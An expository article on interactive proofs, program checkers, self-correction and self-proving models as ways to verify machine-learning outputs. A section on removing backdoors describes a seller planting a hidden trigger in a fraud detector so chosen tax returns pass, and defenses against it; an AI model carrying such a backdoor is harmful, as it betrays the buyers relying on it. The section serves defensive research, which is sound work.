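# Self-Proving Models and Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning

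## What does it take to convince a checker who does not trust you?

An interactive proof is a conversation with fixed rules in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The prover may have enormous computing power and may lie. The verifier has limited time and can make random choices. Computer scientists introduced these proofs in the 1980s to study which claims can be checked quickly, and they soon became a standard tool of cryptography. Machine learning poses a similar problem when a company with a data center trains a model and a customer with a laptop and a little data has to decide whether to rely on it.

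Researchers have applied interactive proofs to machine learning in two ways. A self-proving model gives a proof with each of its answers. In PAC verification, a prover shows that a learned predictor is nearly as good as the best one in a given class. Both build on the theory of proofs and the theory of learning from data. Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan's MIT course *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026) covers both under verification, treating the first as worst-case correctness and the second as average-case quality.

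### Certificates and conversations

The simplest proof is a single message. Suppose the claim is that some way of setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false makes the whole formula true. Finding such a setting may take a very long time, but if the prover sends one, the verifier can easily check it by plugging it in. This message is called a certificate, or witness. NP is the class of problems in which every true claim has a short certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. False claims have no valid certificate, so the verifier never accepts them.

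Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, proposed a more general notion. They let the two parties exchange messages, let both toss coins, let the verifier keep its tosses secret, and tolerated a small probability of error. Two conditions define an interactive proof:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, there is an honest prover, one that follows the protocol, whom the verifier accepts with high probability.
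- Soundness: if the claim is false, then whatever strategy a prover uses, the verifier accepts with at most a small probability. The highest probability that any prover can reach is the soundness error, s.

Completeness concerns one well-behaved prover, while soundness covers every possible prover, even one with unlimited computing power. Argument systems are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the verifier does not need to know the program of the machine it is talking to, and has to trust only that its own coin flips are random. A verifier can therefore interact with a neural network without looking inside it. A rejection does not show that the claim is false, because a poor prover can fail to establish a true claim.

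The verifier's coin tosses are essential. Without them, a prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation as a certificate, so only claims in NP would be provable. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson report in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that the same limit applies if the soundness error must be exactly zero. Any proof system for claims without certificates must therefore leave some chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. The chance of rejecting a true claim, however, can always be reduced to zero without losing any provable claims.

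A verifier can easily reduce its chance of being fooled by repeating the protocol. The University of Washington lecture notes *Permanent and Interactive Proofs* define interactive proofs so that the verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3. If the two parties run such a protocol k times with fresh randomness and the verifier takes the majority result, a standard bound on averages limits the probability of a wrong verdict to e^(−k/18), so 249 runs bring it below one in a million. Fewer runs are needed when the honest prover never fails, because the verifier can then demand success in every run, which reduces the soundness error from s to s^k.

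### Two graphs and a secret coin

The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabeling the vertices of one turns it into the other. That relabeling serves as a certificate that the graphs are isomorphic, but nobody knows a short certificate that works in general for showing that two graphs are not isomorphic. Trying every relabeling is impractical even for small graphs, since 20 vertices allow about 2.4 × 10^18 of them.

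Goldreich and colleagues gave an interactive proof of non-isomorphism. Both parties see the two graphs, G₀ and G₁, and a round goes as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph's vertices at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover replies with 0 or 1, naming the graph that H came from.
4. The verifier compares the reply with its coin, and rejects the claim if they differ.

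A star with one vertex joined to three others has four vertices and three edges, as does a path of four vertices in a row. Only the star has a vertex where three edges meet, however the verifier shuffles the labels, so an honest prover always names the right graph, a property called perfect completeness.

Suppose instead that a lying prover claims that two graphs differ when they are really the same path with different labels. For any H the verifier might send, exactly as many relabelings of G₀ produce H as relabelings of G₁. H is therefore equally likely to have come from either graph, and the prover can only guess the coin, however much it computes. It passes one round with probability 1/2 and 20 independent rounds with probability 1/2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. The rounds can run in parallel, and in the published protocol the verifier sends all its shuffled graphs in one message and the prover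 answers them in another.

The protocol depends on secrecy, because a prover who saw the coin could simply repeat it. But secrecy is only a convenience for the designer. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that any claim with an interactive proof also has one in which the verifier's coins are public, though it needs two extra messages. A more lasting difference from certificates is that anyone can check a relabeling years later, while a record of 20 shuffled graphs and 20 correct replies should persuade only someone who trusts that the coins were random and that the prover had not seen them. Two colluding parties could produce the same record for any pair of graphs.

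The honest prover here must be able to tell isomorphic graphs from others. This is nearly feasible, because László Babai's algorithm takes only slightly more than polynomial time. For other problems, the prover's work may be far harder. The theorem IP = PSPACE, proved in 1990, shows that the claims with interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can decide using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It does not settle whether an honest prover can do its part in a reasonable time, and most theorists believe that it cannot for the hardest of these claims. That belief would follow from P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly. In late November 2026, Aaronson (2026) wrote about a run of AI-made proofs in complexity theory in a post titled *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. He thought a proof of the conjecture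 was "not far", but did not report one.

A company selling a model needs a prover that runs in a practical amount of time. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, therefore require doubly efficient proofs, meaning that both the verifier and the honest prover are efficient. Soundness must still hold against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power.

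### Learning from data

In the graph protocol, both parties can read the whole input, but claims about machine learning usually concern a probability distribution over cases that have not come up yet, which neither party can read in full. The usual framework for such claims is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

Let x be a loan application and y be 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. An unknown distribution D generates the pairs (x, y). A predictor, or hypothesis, is a function h that assigns 0 or 1 to every x, and its loss is the probability that it gets a random case wrong:

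L(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D.

A hypothesis class H is a set of candidate predictors, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. L(H) is the lowest loss that members of the class can reach or approach. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a predictor h with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε. In the name, "probably" refers to the allowed chance of failure δ, and "approximately" refers to the allowed excess loss ε.

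About 740 random examples are enough to estimate the loss of one fixed predictor to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whether the predictor is a two-line rule or a giant neural network. Learning a predictor takes more data because the learner has to compare many candidates on the same examples, and in a rich class some bad predictor is likely to look good by luck.

The VC dimension, d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this richness. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling those points with 0s and 1s, some member of the class produces exactly that labeling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Rules of the form "predict 1 if x is at least t", for a number x and a threshold t, have d = 1 because they can give a single point either label, but none of them labels the smaller of two points 1 and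 the larger 0. Rules that predict 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it have d = 2 because they can label two points in all four ways, but cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 in increasing order.

Up to a constant factor, learning requires (d + log(1/δ))/ε² random examples, and that many are also enough. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the term d/ε² is 400,000, while the corresponding term for measuring one predictor, 1/ε², is 400. This difference makes it plausible that checking a learned predictor could take far fewer examples than learning one.

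Whether verifying takes fewer examples than learning depends on what we can assume about the class. In the realizable case, we know that some member of the class has zero loss, or loss arbitrarily close to zero. A predictor that is nearly the best in the class is therefore nearly always right. The verifier can check a proposed predictor by measuring its loss on about 1/ε² examples, regardless of d, without further interaction with the prover.

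The agnostic case makes no such assumption, and real data usually fall into this case. Two applicants with identical forms can behave differently, so even an ideal predictor makes mistakes. The verifier can still measure the loss of the predictor it is offered. But as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, a loss of, say, 15% could be very good or very poor compared with the rest of the class, and the verifier cannot tell which without knowing something about L(H), which depends on every member of the class. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy and a buyer who needs a benchmark to compare it with before deciding.

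The resources needed also depend on how a party accesses the data. Learning theorists distinguish three kinds of access. Random samples are pairs (x, y) drawn from D, like the records in a file of past loans. A membership query is a request for the label of a point that the asker chooses. In medicine or chemistry, answering one could require a new experiment, which may be expensive or impossible. A statistical query is a request for the approximate average of some quantity over D, such as the share of applicants over 60 who repaid, and the asker sees no individual records.

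Choosing one's questions helps a lot with the threshold rules. Suppose the labels switch from 0 to 1 at an unknown point between 0 and 1. Ten membership queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, locate the switch to within a thousandth. Getting that close with uniformly random samples takes on the order of a thousand of them. Statistical queries are weaker than random samples, since anyone with enough samples can compute the averages themselves. A verifier may have both less data and a weaker kind of access than the prover.

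### Two claims that can be proved

A user of a model might want a proof of either of two claims. The first is that a particular answer is correct, meaning that for the input x, the output y agrees with the ground truth (the function or relation that determines which outputs are right). The second is that a learned predictor is nearly the best in its class, meaning that its loss on D is at most L(H) + ε.

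Cryptographers can prove that a computer ran a program as promised, but Goldwasser and colleagues explain why a buyer of a model needs more than that. The seller may have trained the model on skewed data, and even flawless training on good data can get stuck at a poor result. In both cases, a proof that the training ran correctly would still be valid.

A proof that a predictor is nearly the best does not show that any particular answer is correct. Suppose a bank has a sound proof that its loan model, with 80% accuracy, is within one percentage point of the best in its class. The model is still wrong about one applicant in five, and the proof does not show which ones. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) makes the same point about language models. A test can establish that a model is 99% accurate on average, but the user still has to decide whether to trust a particular output.

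Conversely, proving that a program's answer is correct on one input does not show that the program is close to the best in its class. Suppose a program answers "not isomorphic" to every pair of graphs. It is right about the star and the path, and 20 rounds with an honest prover establish this with an error below one in a million. But suppose half the pairs in a distribution are isomorphic, and the graphs in each remaining pair differ, as the star and the path do, in their maximum degree (the largest number of edges that meet at a vertex). The program is wrong on half of these pairs, while the rule "answer 'isomorphic' if the maximum degrees agree, and 'not isomorphic' otherwise" is always right. In any class that contains this rule, the program's error rate is therefore 50 percentage points higher than the best.

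## How can an unreliable program be checked on the input at hand?

Untrusted answers were a problem for users of ordinary software long before machine learning. The slides *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* give an example from the mathematics system Mathematica 4.2. When a user asked for the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2, the program returned 2, although no such x exists. This mistake is obvious, but in a problem with thousands of constraints the user would have no way to notice a similar one.

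No general procedure can decide whether a program is right on every input. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) proposed the more modest goal of checking the one answer the user needs.

### Program checkers

A program checker is a randomized algorithm that receives an input x and may run the program P on x and on other inputs. It then reports "correct" or "faulty". Arvind and Torán (1996), in *A nonadaptive NC Checker for Permutation Group Intersection*, restate Blum and Kannan's definition as two conditions, which must hold for every program P and every whole number k that the user picks:

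- If P is right on every input, the checker reports "correct" with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k).
- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker reports "faulty" with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k).

Many checkers, including the ones described below, exceed the first condition by never flagging a program that is right everywhere. Neither condition covers a program that is right on x but wrong elsewhere, so the checker may give either report. A report of "faulty" therefore means that P has a bug somewhere, though its answer on x may still be right.

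The checker may call the program P for more answers because a single yes or no gives it little to check. It can compare these answers, much as a verifier gets more information by asking a prover questions.

The checker must also do less work than solving the problem. Otherwise it could compute the answer itself and compare it with P's. But a user with a trusted solver would not need P, and a second solver as complicated as P could have bugs of its own. Arvind and Torán measure the work by the checker's running time, excluding P's response time, and by the number of calls that have to wait for earlier answers.

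### Checking graph isomorphism

Suppose a program P is meant to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic. In *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) describe a checker that treats P's two possible answers differently.

If P answers "not isomorphic" for G₀ and G₁, the checker runs the graph non-isomorphism protocol with P as the prover. It secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels to get H, and asks P whether G₀ and H are isomorphic. A correct program answers yes exactly when H came from G₀. If P's original answer was wrong, the two graphs are isomorphic and H is equally likely to have come from either, so P's reply matches the checker's choice with probability 1/2. After k trials, the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 2^(−k).

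If P answers "isomorphic", the checker uses P to find a relabeling. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Mark a vertex of G₀ by attaching a clique, a set of new vertices all joined to one another, that is larger than the graph itself.
2. Attach the same clique to each vertex of G₁ in turn, and ask P whether the two marked graphs are isomorphic. When P says yes, pair the two marked vertices and leave the marks in place.
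3. Repeat with a clique of a new size for each remaining vertex.
4. Compare the two graphs edge by edge under this pairing. Report "faulty" if they differ, or if some vertex found no partner.

For graphs with 20 vertices, this takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 calls, and the checker doesn't have to search through the relabelings. It never accepts a wrong answer of "isomorphic", because no pairing of the vertices of two non-isomorphic graphs passes the last step.

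The program that answers "not isomorphic" to every pair is right about the star and the path. But with the star as G₀, each trial has a 1/2 chance of testing the program on the star and a shuffled copy of it, and the program wrongly answers "not isomorphic". Twenty trials catch the program with probability 1 − 1/2^20. An honest prover could have defended the same answer about the star and the path by answering these follow-up questions correctly.

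### Which problems have checkers?

Both halves of this checker use P only to answer questions about graph isomorphism. Arvind and Torán quote a more general theorem. A yes-or-no problem has a polynomial-time checker if its yes answers and its no answers both have interactive proofs, and the honest prover in each proof can do its part in polynomial time by asking for solutions to instances of the same problem.

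The checker runs both the verifier and the honest prover, and sends the prover's questions to P. When P is right everywhere, the prover follows its strategy correctly, so the verifier accepts, by completeness. When P is wrong on x, the claim under test is false, so by soundness the verifier is unlikely to accept it, whatever P returns.

Many interactive proofs require the prover to do more than decide the problem. In Arora and Barak's example, the public-coin protocol for graph non-isomorphism, the prover must find a relabeled graph that a random function sends to a random value. This seems harder than deciding isomorphism. In the known proof that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment, the prover must compute sums of exponentially many terms, which a program that only decides satisfiability does not supply. In 2007, Arora and Barak listed as an open question whether weaker provers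 could carry out either kind of proof.

A program can be easier to check if it outputs more than the answer. Arvind and Torán report that Blum and Kannan gave a fast parallel checker for the extended greatest common divisor problem in only a few lines, but left the plain version open. In the extended version, a program that claims that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 must also supply integers u and v with 12u + 18v = 6, such as u = −1 and v = 1. The checker confirms that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 12 and 18 also divides 12u + 18v, which is 6, so none can be larger than 6. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* recommends that programs in general return each answer with evidence that users can easily check.

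### Checking a matrix product

Some checkers never need to call the program. The best-known example is Rūsiņš Freivalds' check, from the 1970s, of whether C = AB for three given n × n matrices A, B and C. The schoolbook method of computing AB takes about n³ multiplications.

Freivalds' check picks a vector r of n entries, each randomly 0 or 1. It computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. Because it multiplies B by r first, the check needs only three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications. If C = AB, the two sides always agree.

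Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the program returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the check catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the check misses it. The check catches this error exactly when the second entry of r is 1, so it misses the error half the time.

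A wrong product passes each trial with probability at most 1/2. If C ≠ AB, the matrix AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Once the other entries of r are fixed, changing r's j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of (AB − C)r, so at most one of the two values can make that entry zero. The probability that a wrong product passes 20 trials is therefore at most one in a million. For n = 1,000, those 20 trials take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the schoolbook method.

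### From detecting errors to correcting them

When a checker reports "faulty", the user still has no answer. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) showed how to get right answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes the method as a pair of procedures. A self-tester establishes that the program is right on most inputs, and a self-corrector then uses the program to compute the function on any input.

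Suppose P claims to compute f(x) = 7x modulo 101, so that every result wraps around at 101. This function is linear in the sense that

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y.

The linearity test picks x and y at random and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). If P fails this test with probability ρ < 2/9, then some linear function agrees with P on all but at most a fraction 2ρ of the inputs. The value of this function at x is the most common value of P(x + r) − P(r) over all r. Both 7x and 8x pass the test because they are linear, so a tester checking for 7x must also confirm that the linear function equals 7 at x = 1, which determines its other values.

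To correct P at an input x, the corrector picks r at random and computes P(x + r) − P(r). For x = 3 and r = 50, it runs P on 53 and 50 and doesn't need to run it on 3. If P is right on both inputs, it returns 68 and 47, and the difference is 21, which is f(3).

Let P be wrong on a fraction δ of the inputs. Since r is uniformly random, P(r) is wrong with probability δ. For any fixed x, x + r is also uniformly random, so P(x + r) is wrong with the same probability. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 2δ, even if the errors are related. With δ = 5%, each trial is right with probability at least 90% on every input, including those where P is always wrong. The most common result of 15 trials has at most about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being wrong.

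This relies on a property called random self-reducibility. A function is randomly self-reducible if one can compute its value at any input from its values at random inputs, each with a distribution that does not depend on the original input. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan's MIT course traces the idea to papers from 1982, 1989 and 1990.

The permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries like the determinant but without minus signs, also has this property, and theorists believe that computing it is very hard. Arora and Barak present Richard Lipton's 1988 method for n × n matrices over a finite field with more than 3n elements. To find the permanent of A:

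1. Pick a random matrix R and form A + tR for t = 1, 2, …, n + 1. Each of these matrices is uniformly random.
2. Ask the program for their permanents. As t varies, the permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so n + 1 correct values determine it.
3. Evaluate that polynomial at t = 0, where the matrix is A.

If the program is wrong on at most 1/(3n) of all matrices, all n + 1 answers are right with probability about 2/3. The same method works for any polynomial of degree d over a large enough finite field. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, state the method for a model that is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of the inputs. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) uses a more elaborate corrector that tolerates errors on a quarter of the inputs, regardless of the degree.

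A majority vote fails when right answers are rare. *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (2026) considers programs that compute a linear map correctly on only a small fraction ε of inputs. In an easier version of the problem, the program returns either the right answer or no answer, and a non-quantum procedure can repair it.

### What carries over to trained models

These methods use only a program's answers, so the program could be a neural network. Freivalds' check is the easiest to apply, since matrix products make up most of a network's arithmetic. A customer could use it to check the matrix products a cloud company returns, with some tolerance for rounding. This would confirm the company's arithmetic, but the network could still give a wrong answer.

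Checking a trained model's answer is difficult because a checker is only guaranteed to accept programs that are right on every input, and trained models rarely are. So it may flag a model with 99% accuracy as faulty even on an input the model gets right. To address this, self-proving models are trained to answer the verifier's questions as well as the user's.

Self-correction tolerates errors but needs algebraic structure, which most learned tasks lack. Suppose a model reads chest X-rays with 95% accuracy. Adding a random image to an X-ray produces static, and the model's accuracy on real X-rays does not extend to static. Even if the model labeled two such images correctly, no known formula would combine the labels into a diagnosis.

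Some components of a network have the right structure. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) presents a system that discovers random self-reductions, including one for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a common building block of neural networks. A reduction exists because the ratio σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals e^x. Dividing the ratio at x + r by the ratio at r therefore gives the ratio at x, which determines σ(x). This can correct a faulty implementation of the sigmoid, but not a mistake in what the network has learned.

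### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies self-correction to backdoors, hidden flaws that let an attacker control a model's output on chosen inputs. In its example, a tax authority buys a fraud detector with 90% accuracy. The seller has built the detector to pass any return that contains a certain small change, such as a particular way of abbreviating the street address. The seller then charges tax evaders for the right change. Accuracy tests on random returns do not reveal the backdoor. Earlier work by Goldwasser and others showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

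A self-corrector can remove errors without finding them. The cleaned model must be essentially the same whichever accurate model the seller supplied, so the seller cannot influence particular answers. The buyer can measure the supplied model's accuracy with a few random examples, but has to assume that the ground truth is close to a function of some known, structured type. The seller must not control the ground truth.

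One of their results covers labels that are close to a linear function of n real numbers, with inputs spread uniformly over a bounded convex region. The usual formula fails here. For a random point u in the region, x − u may lie outside it, and the distribution of x − u depends on x, which the attacker may choose. Goldwasser and colleagues proceed differently:

1. Pick a point u uniformly from the region.
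2. Pick a second point u′ on the line from x through u, in such a way that u′, taken by itself, is also uniform over the region.
3. Draw a straight line through the model's answers at u and u′, and read off its value at x.
4. Repeat, and take the median of the results.

The second step should not choose u′ uniformly along the line. Suppose the region is a ball in 10 dimensions and x is its center. A uniform choice would put u′ in the inner ball with half the radius 50% of the time, although that ball contains only 1/1,024 of the volume. An attacker could then spoil half the trials by corrupting the model only there, while barely affecting its measured accuracy. The correct procedure picks points near the center far less often.

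The method needs no labeled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n of them, and the number of calls to the model does not grow with n. However, the method loses precision, because small errors at distant points become large ones at x. To guarantee corrected predictions within δ, the theorem requires the supplied model to be within δ/(20n) on most inputs, which is δ/2,000 when n = 100. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a refined version that also uses labeled examples reduces this loss somewhat and prevents the attacker from shifting the average prediction.

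The method extends to polynomials, but the loss grows quickly with the degree. For polynomials of degree 2 in 100 variables, the constants in the proof require the supplied model to be about four billion times more precise than the corrected one. For a closely related task, a loss that grows as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to the degree, is provably unavoidable.

A different method handles yes-or-no labels on strings of n bits. Any function that assigns such labels is a weighted sum of parities, each of which is +1 or −1 depending on whether a certain set of the bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The method applies when every nonzero weight in the ground truth is at least a threshold τ in absolute value. It queries the model to find the parities with large weights, discards the model's own weights, and estimates new ones from fresh random examples. An attacker cannot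 hide or add a large weight without a measurable loss of accuracy.

This covers decision trees whose depth is at most the base-2 logarithm of n. Cleaning a model of such a tree takes polynomial time, while theorists conjecture that learning the tree from random examples alone takes longer. However, the supplied model must already be extremely accurate. For 128-bit inputs and trees of depth 7, the theorem allows it to be wrong on about 1 input in 590,000.

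Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, that defense can be faster than learning. For decision trees of polynomial size and uniformly random inputs, their defense takes only as long as evaluating one tree. In their model the attacker chooses the true function but not the input on which the defender must answer correctly, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input instead.

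Randomized smoothing, a common defense against small malicious changes to an input, takes a majority vote over the model's answers at points near x. It does not need an algebraic formula for the ground truth, but Alam and Saalmann explain that an attacker who trains the model can corrupt its answers throughout the neighborhood of x. Self-correction spreads its queries over the entire distribution, where an attacker cannot corrupt many answers without lowering the model's overall accuracy.

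No method of this kind can take less work than learning for every distribution. If an honest seller supplies the ground truth itself, cleaning the model amounts to learning with membership queries. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman that such queries give essentially no advantage when nothing is known about the distribution. Removing a backdoor does not prove that any answer is correct, since the cleaned model can still make ordinary mistakes.

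Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader families of real-world data have enough structure for their approach. Alam and Saalmann's notes from an April 2026 MIT lecture list as open the more specific question of whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. If it were, one could recover the right answer to a particular question from a language model's answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

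## What does a self-proving model guarantee that test accuracy does not?

A program checker may flag a model that is usually right, but a developer can instead train the model to prove that its answers are correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) formally defines these self-proving models. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

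*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* opens with an example in which Bob, who is studying for an algebra exam, asks a language model a question he cannot solve. The model answers 42. Bob knows the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but his question may be one of those it gets wrong. An explanation in words may not help, because language models can produce convincing arguments for wrong answers. Bob needs a proof he can check by a fixed procedure.

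### The definitions

The definitions use a distribution μ over inputs, such as the questions users tend to ask, and a ground truth F*, which assigns one correct output F*(x) to each input x. The model may use randomness, so it can give different outputs for the same input. Its correctness α is the probability that its output equals F*(x) when x is sampled from μ.

A verifier V for F* receives an input x and an output y and takes part in an interactive proof that y = F*(x). V has perfect completeness, so an honest prover can always make it accept the correct output. If y is wrong, no prover can make V accept with probability greater than s.

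A model's Verifiability is the probability that the verifier V accepts the model's output y on an input x drawn from the distribution μ, after the model itself answers V's questions about y. A model is β-self-proving if its Verifiability is at least β.

People write the verifier by hand, with no trained components, and prove its soundness by analyzing the algorithm. Like a program checker, it must also do less work than solving the problem.

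Soundness holds for every input and every prover, including a model that an attacker with full knowledge of V's code has trained to fool V. Verifiability holds only on average over μ, because Amit and colleagues do not expect training to produce a perfect prover. Completeness does not help with an imperfect prover, because one that nearly follows the honest strategy may still fail to convince V.

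### Why Verifiability implies correctness

When V accepts, the model's output is either right or wrong, so β is the sum of two probabilities:

β = Pr[V accepts and y is right] + Pr[V accepts and y is wrong].

The first term is at most α, the probability that y is right. The second is at most s(1 − α), because y is wrong with probability 1 − α and V then accepts with probability at most s. So β is at most α + s, which means that

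α ≥ β − s.

If V accepts 96% of a model's answers and s is 1%, the model is right at least 95% of the time. Keeping the factor 1 − α gives the slightly better bound (β − s)/(1 − s), or just under 96%.

The definition of β does not use the ground truth, so a tester can measure Verifiability without an answer key by running V on fresh inputs. The bound then gives a lower limit on accuracy from this measurement, even for questions whose answers nobody knows.

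High correctness does not imply high Verifiability, however. A model could always be right and never produce a valid proof.

### A proof for a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues use the greatest common divisor (GCD) as their example. The model receives two whole numbers, such as 212 and 159, and outputs 53. Its proof is another pair of whole numbers, known as Bézout coefficients, which here are 1 and −1. The verifier makes two checks:

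1. The coefficients produce the answer: 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.
2. The answer divides both inputs: 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.

Blum and Kannan's checker for the extended GCD problem relies on the same two facts. The divisibility check rules out answers larger than the GCD, and the coefficient check rules out smaller positive ones. For example, the coefficients 2 and −2 produce 106, but 106 does not divide 159. The number 1 divides both inputs, but no coefficients can produce it because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

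The verifier must accept only positive answers, because −53, with the coefficients −1 and 1, also passes both checks. With that restriction, no proof of a wrong answer exists, so s = 0. The verifier uses no randomness and sends no queries, so the proof is an ordinary certificate, the simplest case of the definition. Checking it takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, while Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find a GCD, can take 18 divisions for numbers below 10,000.

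The verifier still rejects some right answers. The GCD of 212 and 159 is 53, but if the model outputs 53 with the coefficients 1 and 1, the first check gives 371, and the verifier rejects. It would accept 53 with either 4 and −5 or −2 and 3. Proving an answer can be much harder than finding it. Two large random whole numbers have a GCD of 1 about 61% of the time, so a program that always outputs 1 is right more often than not, but to prove its answer it would need coefficients that fit the particular pair. In an example from Paradise's lecture, the GCD of 92 and 78 is 2, and the coefficients −11 and 13 prove it.

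### How likely is an accepted answer to be wrong?

Soundness limits the chance that the verifier accepts, given that the answer is wrong. Bob wants to know the chance that the answer is wrong, given that the verifier accepted it. The two can be very different, just as an accurate medical test can produce mostly false alarms when the disease is rare. Dividing the probability of a wrong, accepted answer by the probability of any accepted answer gives

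Pr[y is wrong, given that V accepts] ≤ s(1 − α)/β.

The table applies this bound to two models. The good model is correct 99% of the time and has a Verifiability of 96%. The poor model is correct only 1% of the time but proves all its correct answers, and the verifier accepts its wrong answers as often as soundness allows.

| Soundness error s | Accepted answers that may be wrong, good model | Accepted answers that may be wrong, poor model |
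|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 in 190 | 98% |
| 1% | 1 in 9,600 | 50% |
| One in a million | 1 in 96 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0 | None | None |

With s = 1%, the verifier rejects at least 99% of the poor model's wrong answers. But 99% of the model's answers are wrong, so the wrong answers the verifier accepts can be about as common as the right ones. A user who knows little about a model therefore needs a very small s.

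These figures are averages over inputs. If the model always answers Bob's question wrongly, soundness guarantees only that the verifier accepts with probability at most s, and any answer it does accept is wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give a similar warning in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In their protocol, a person questions a language model about a claim, and a score grows with each check the claim passes. The person accepts the claim once the score is high enough, but the score is not the probability that the claim is true.

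Selective prediction, a statistical alternative, comes closer to what Bob wants to know. The model answers only when some measure of its confidence is high enough, and its developers use labeled examples to limit the error rate among the answers it gives. Zhang and colleagues point out that this limit is an average over new cases from the same distribution as the examples, whereas soundness applies to each false claim separately. A model could therefore stay within the limit and still consistently get one kind of question wrong.

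### Asking again

If the verifier rejects an answer, Amit and colleagues suggest generating another or finding a better model. Trying again is harmless when s = 0. Otherwise, the verifier may accept each new wrong answer with probability up to s. Over k independent tries, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer can reach 1 − (1 − s)^k, which is close to ks when ks is small. With s = 1%, this is 9.6% for ten tries and 63% for a hundred.

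Retrying also creates the most chances for a false acceptance on the hardest questions, because they get the most tries. Suppose a model gives and proves the right answer to 99% of questions but is always wrong on the rest, and the verifier has a 1% chance of accepting a wrong answer on each try. With one try per question, about 1 in 9,900 accepted answers is wrong. With up to 100 tries, about 1 in 157 is wrong. If the user keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, 1% of accepted answers are wrong, the same error rate as with no verifier.

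Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a single question. Let a be the probability that one try produces a right answer that the verifier accepts, and b the probability that it produces any answer that the verifier accepts. The chance of ending up with a right answer within k tries is then

(a/b)(1 − (1 − b)^k).

This grows with k but never exceeds a/b, the share of accepted answers that are right. More tries make the user more likely to get an answer, but they do not make an accepted answer to that question more reliable.

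In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this limit with unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Among programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models failed a more thorough set of tests more often. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of tries was often below ten, even with computing time left out of the calculation. If the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the benefit of a right one, it was sometimes best not to use a weak model at all. Unit tests give no bound on s, and Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers, which accept no wrong proofs, from their conclusion.

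Repeating the verification of each answer reduces this risk. If the verifier accepts only if all t independent runs succeed, the soundness error falls to s^t, so the total risk over k tries is at most ks^t. In the graph non-isomorphism protocol, 30 rounds keep this risk below one in a million over a thousand tries.

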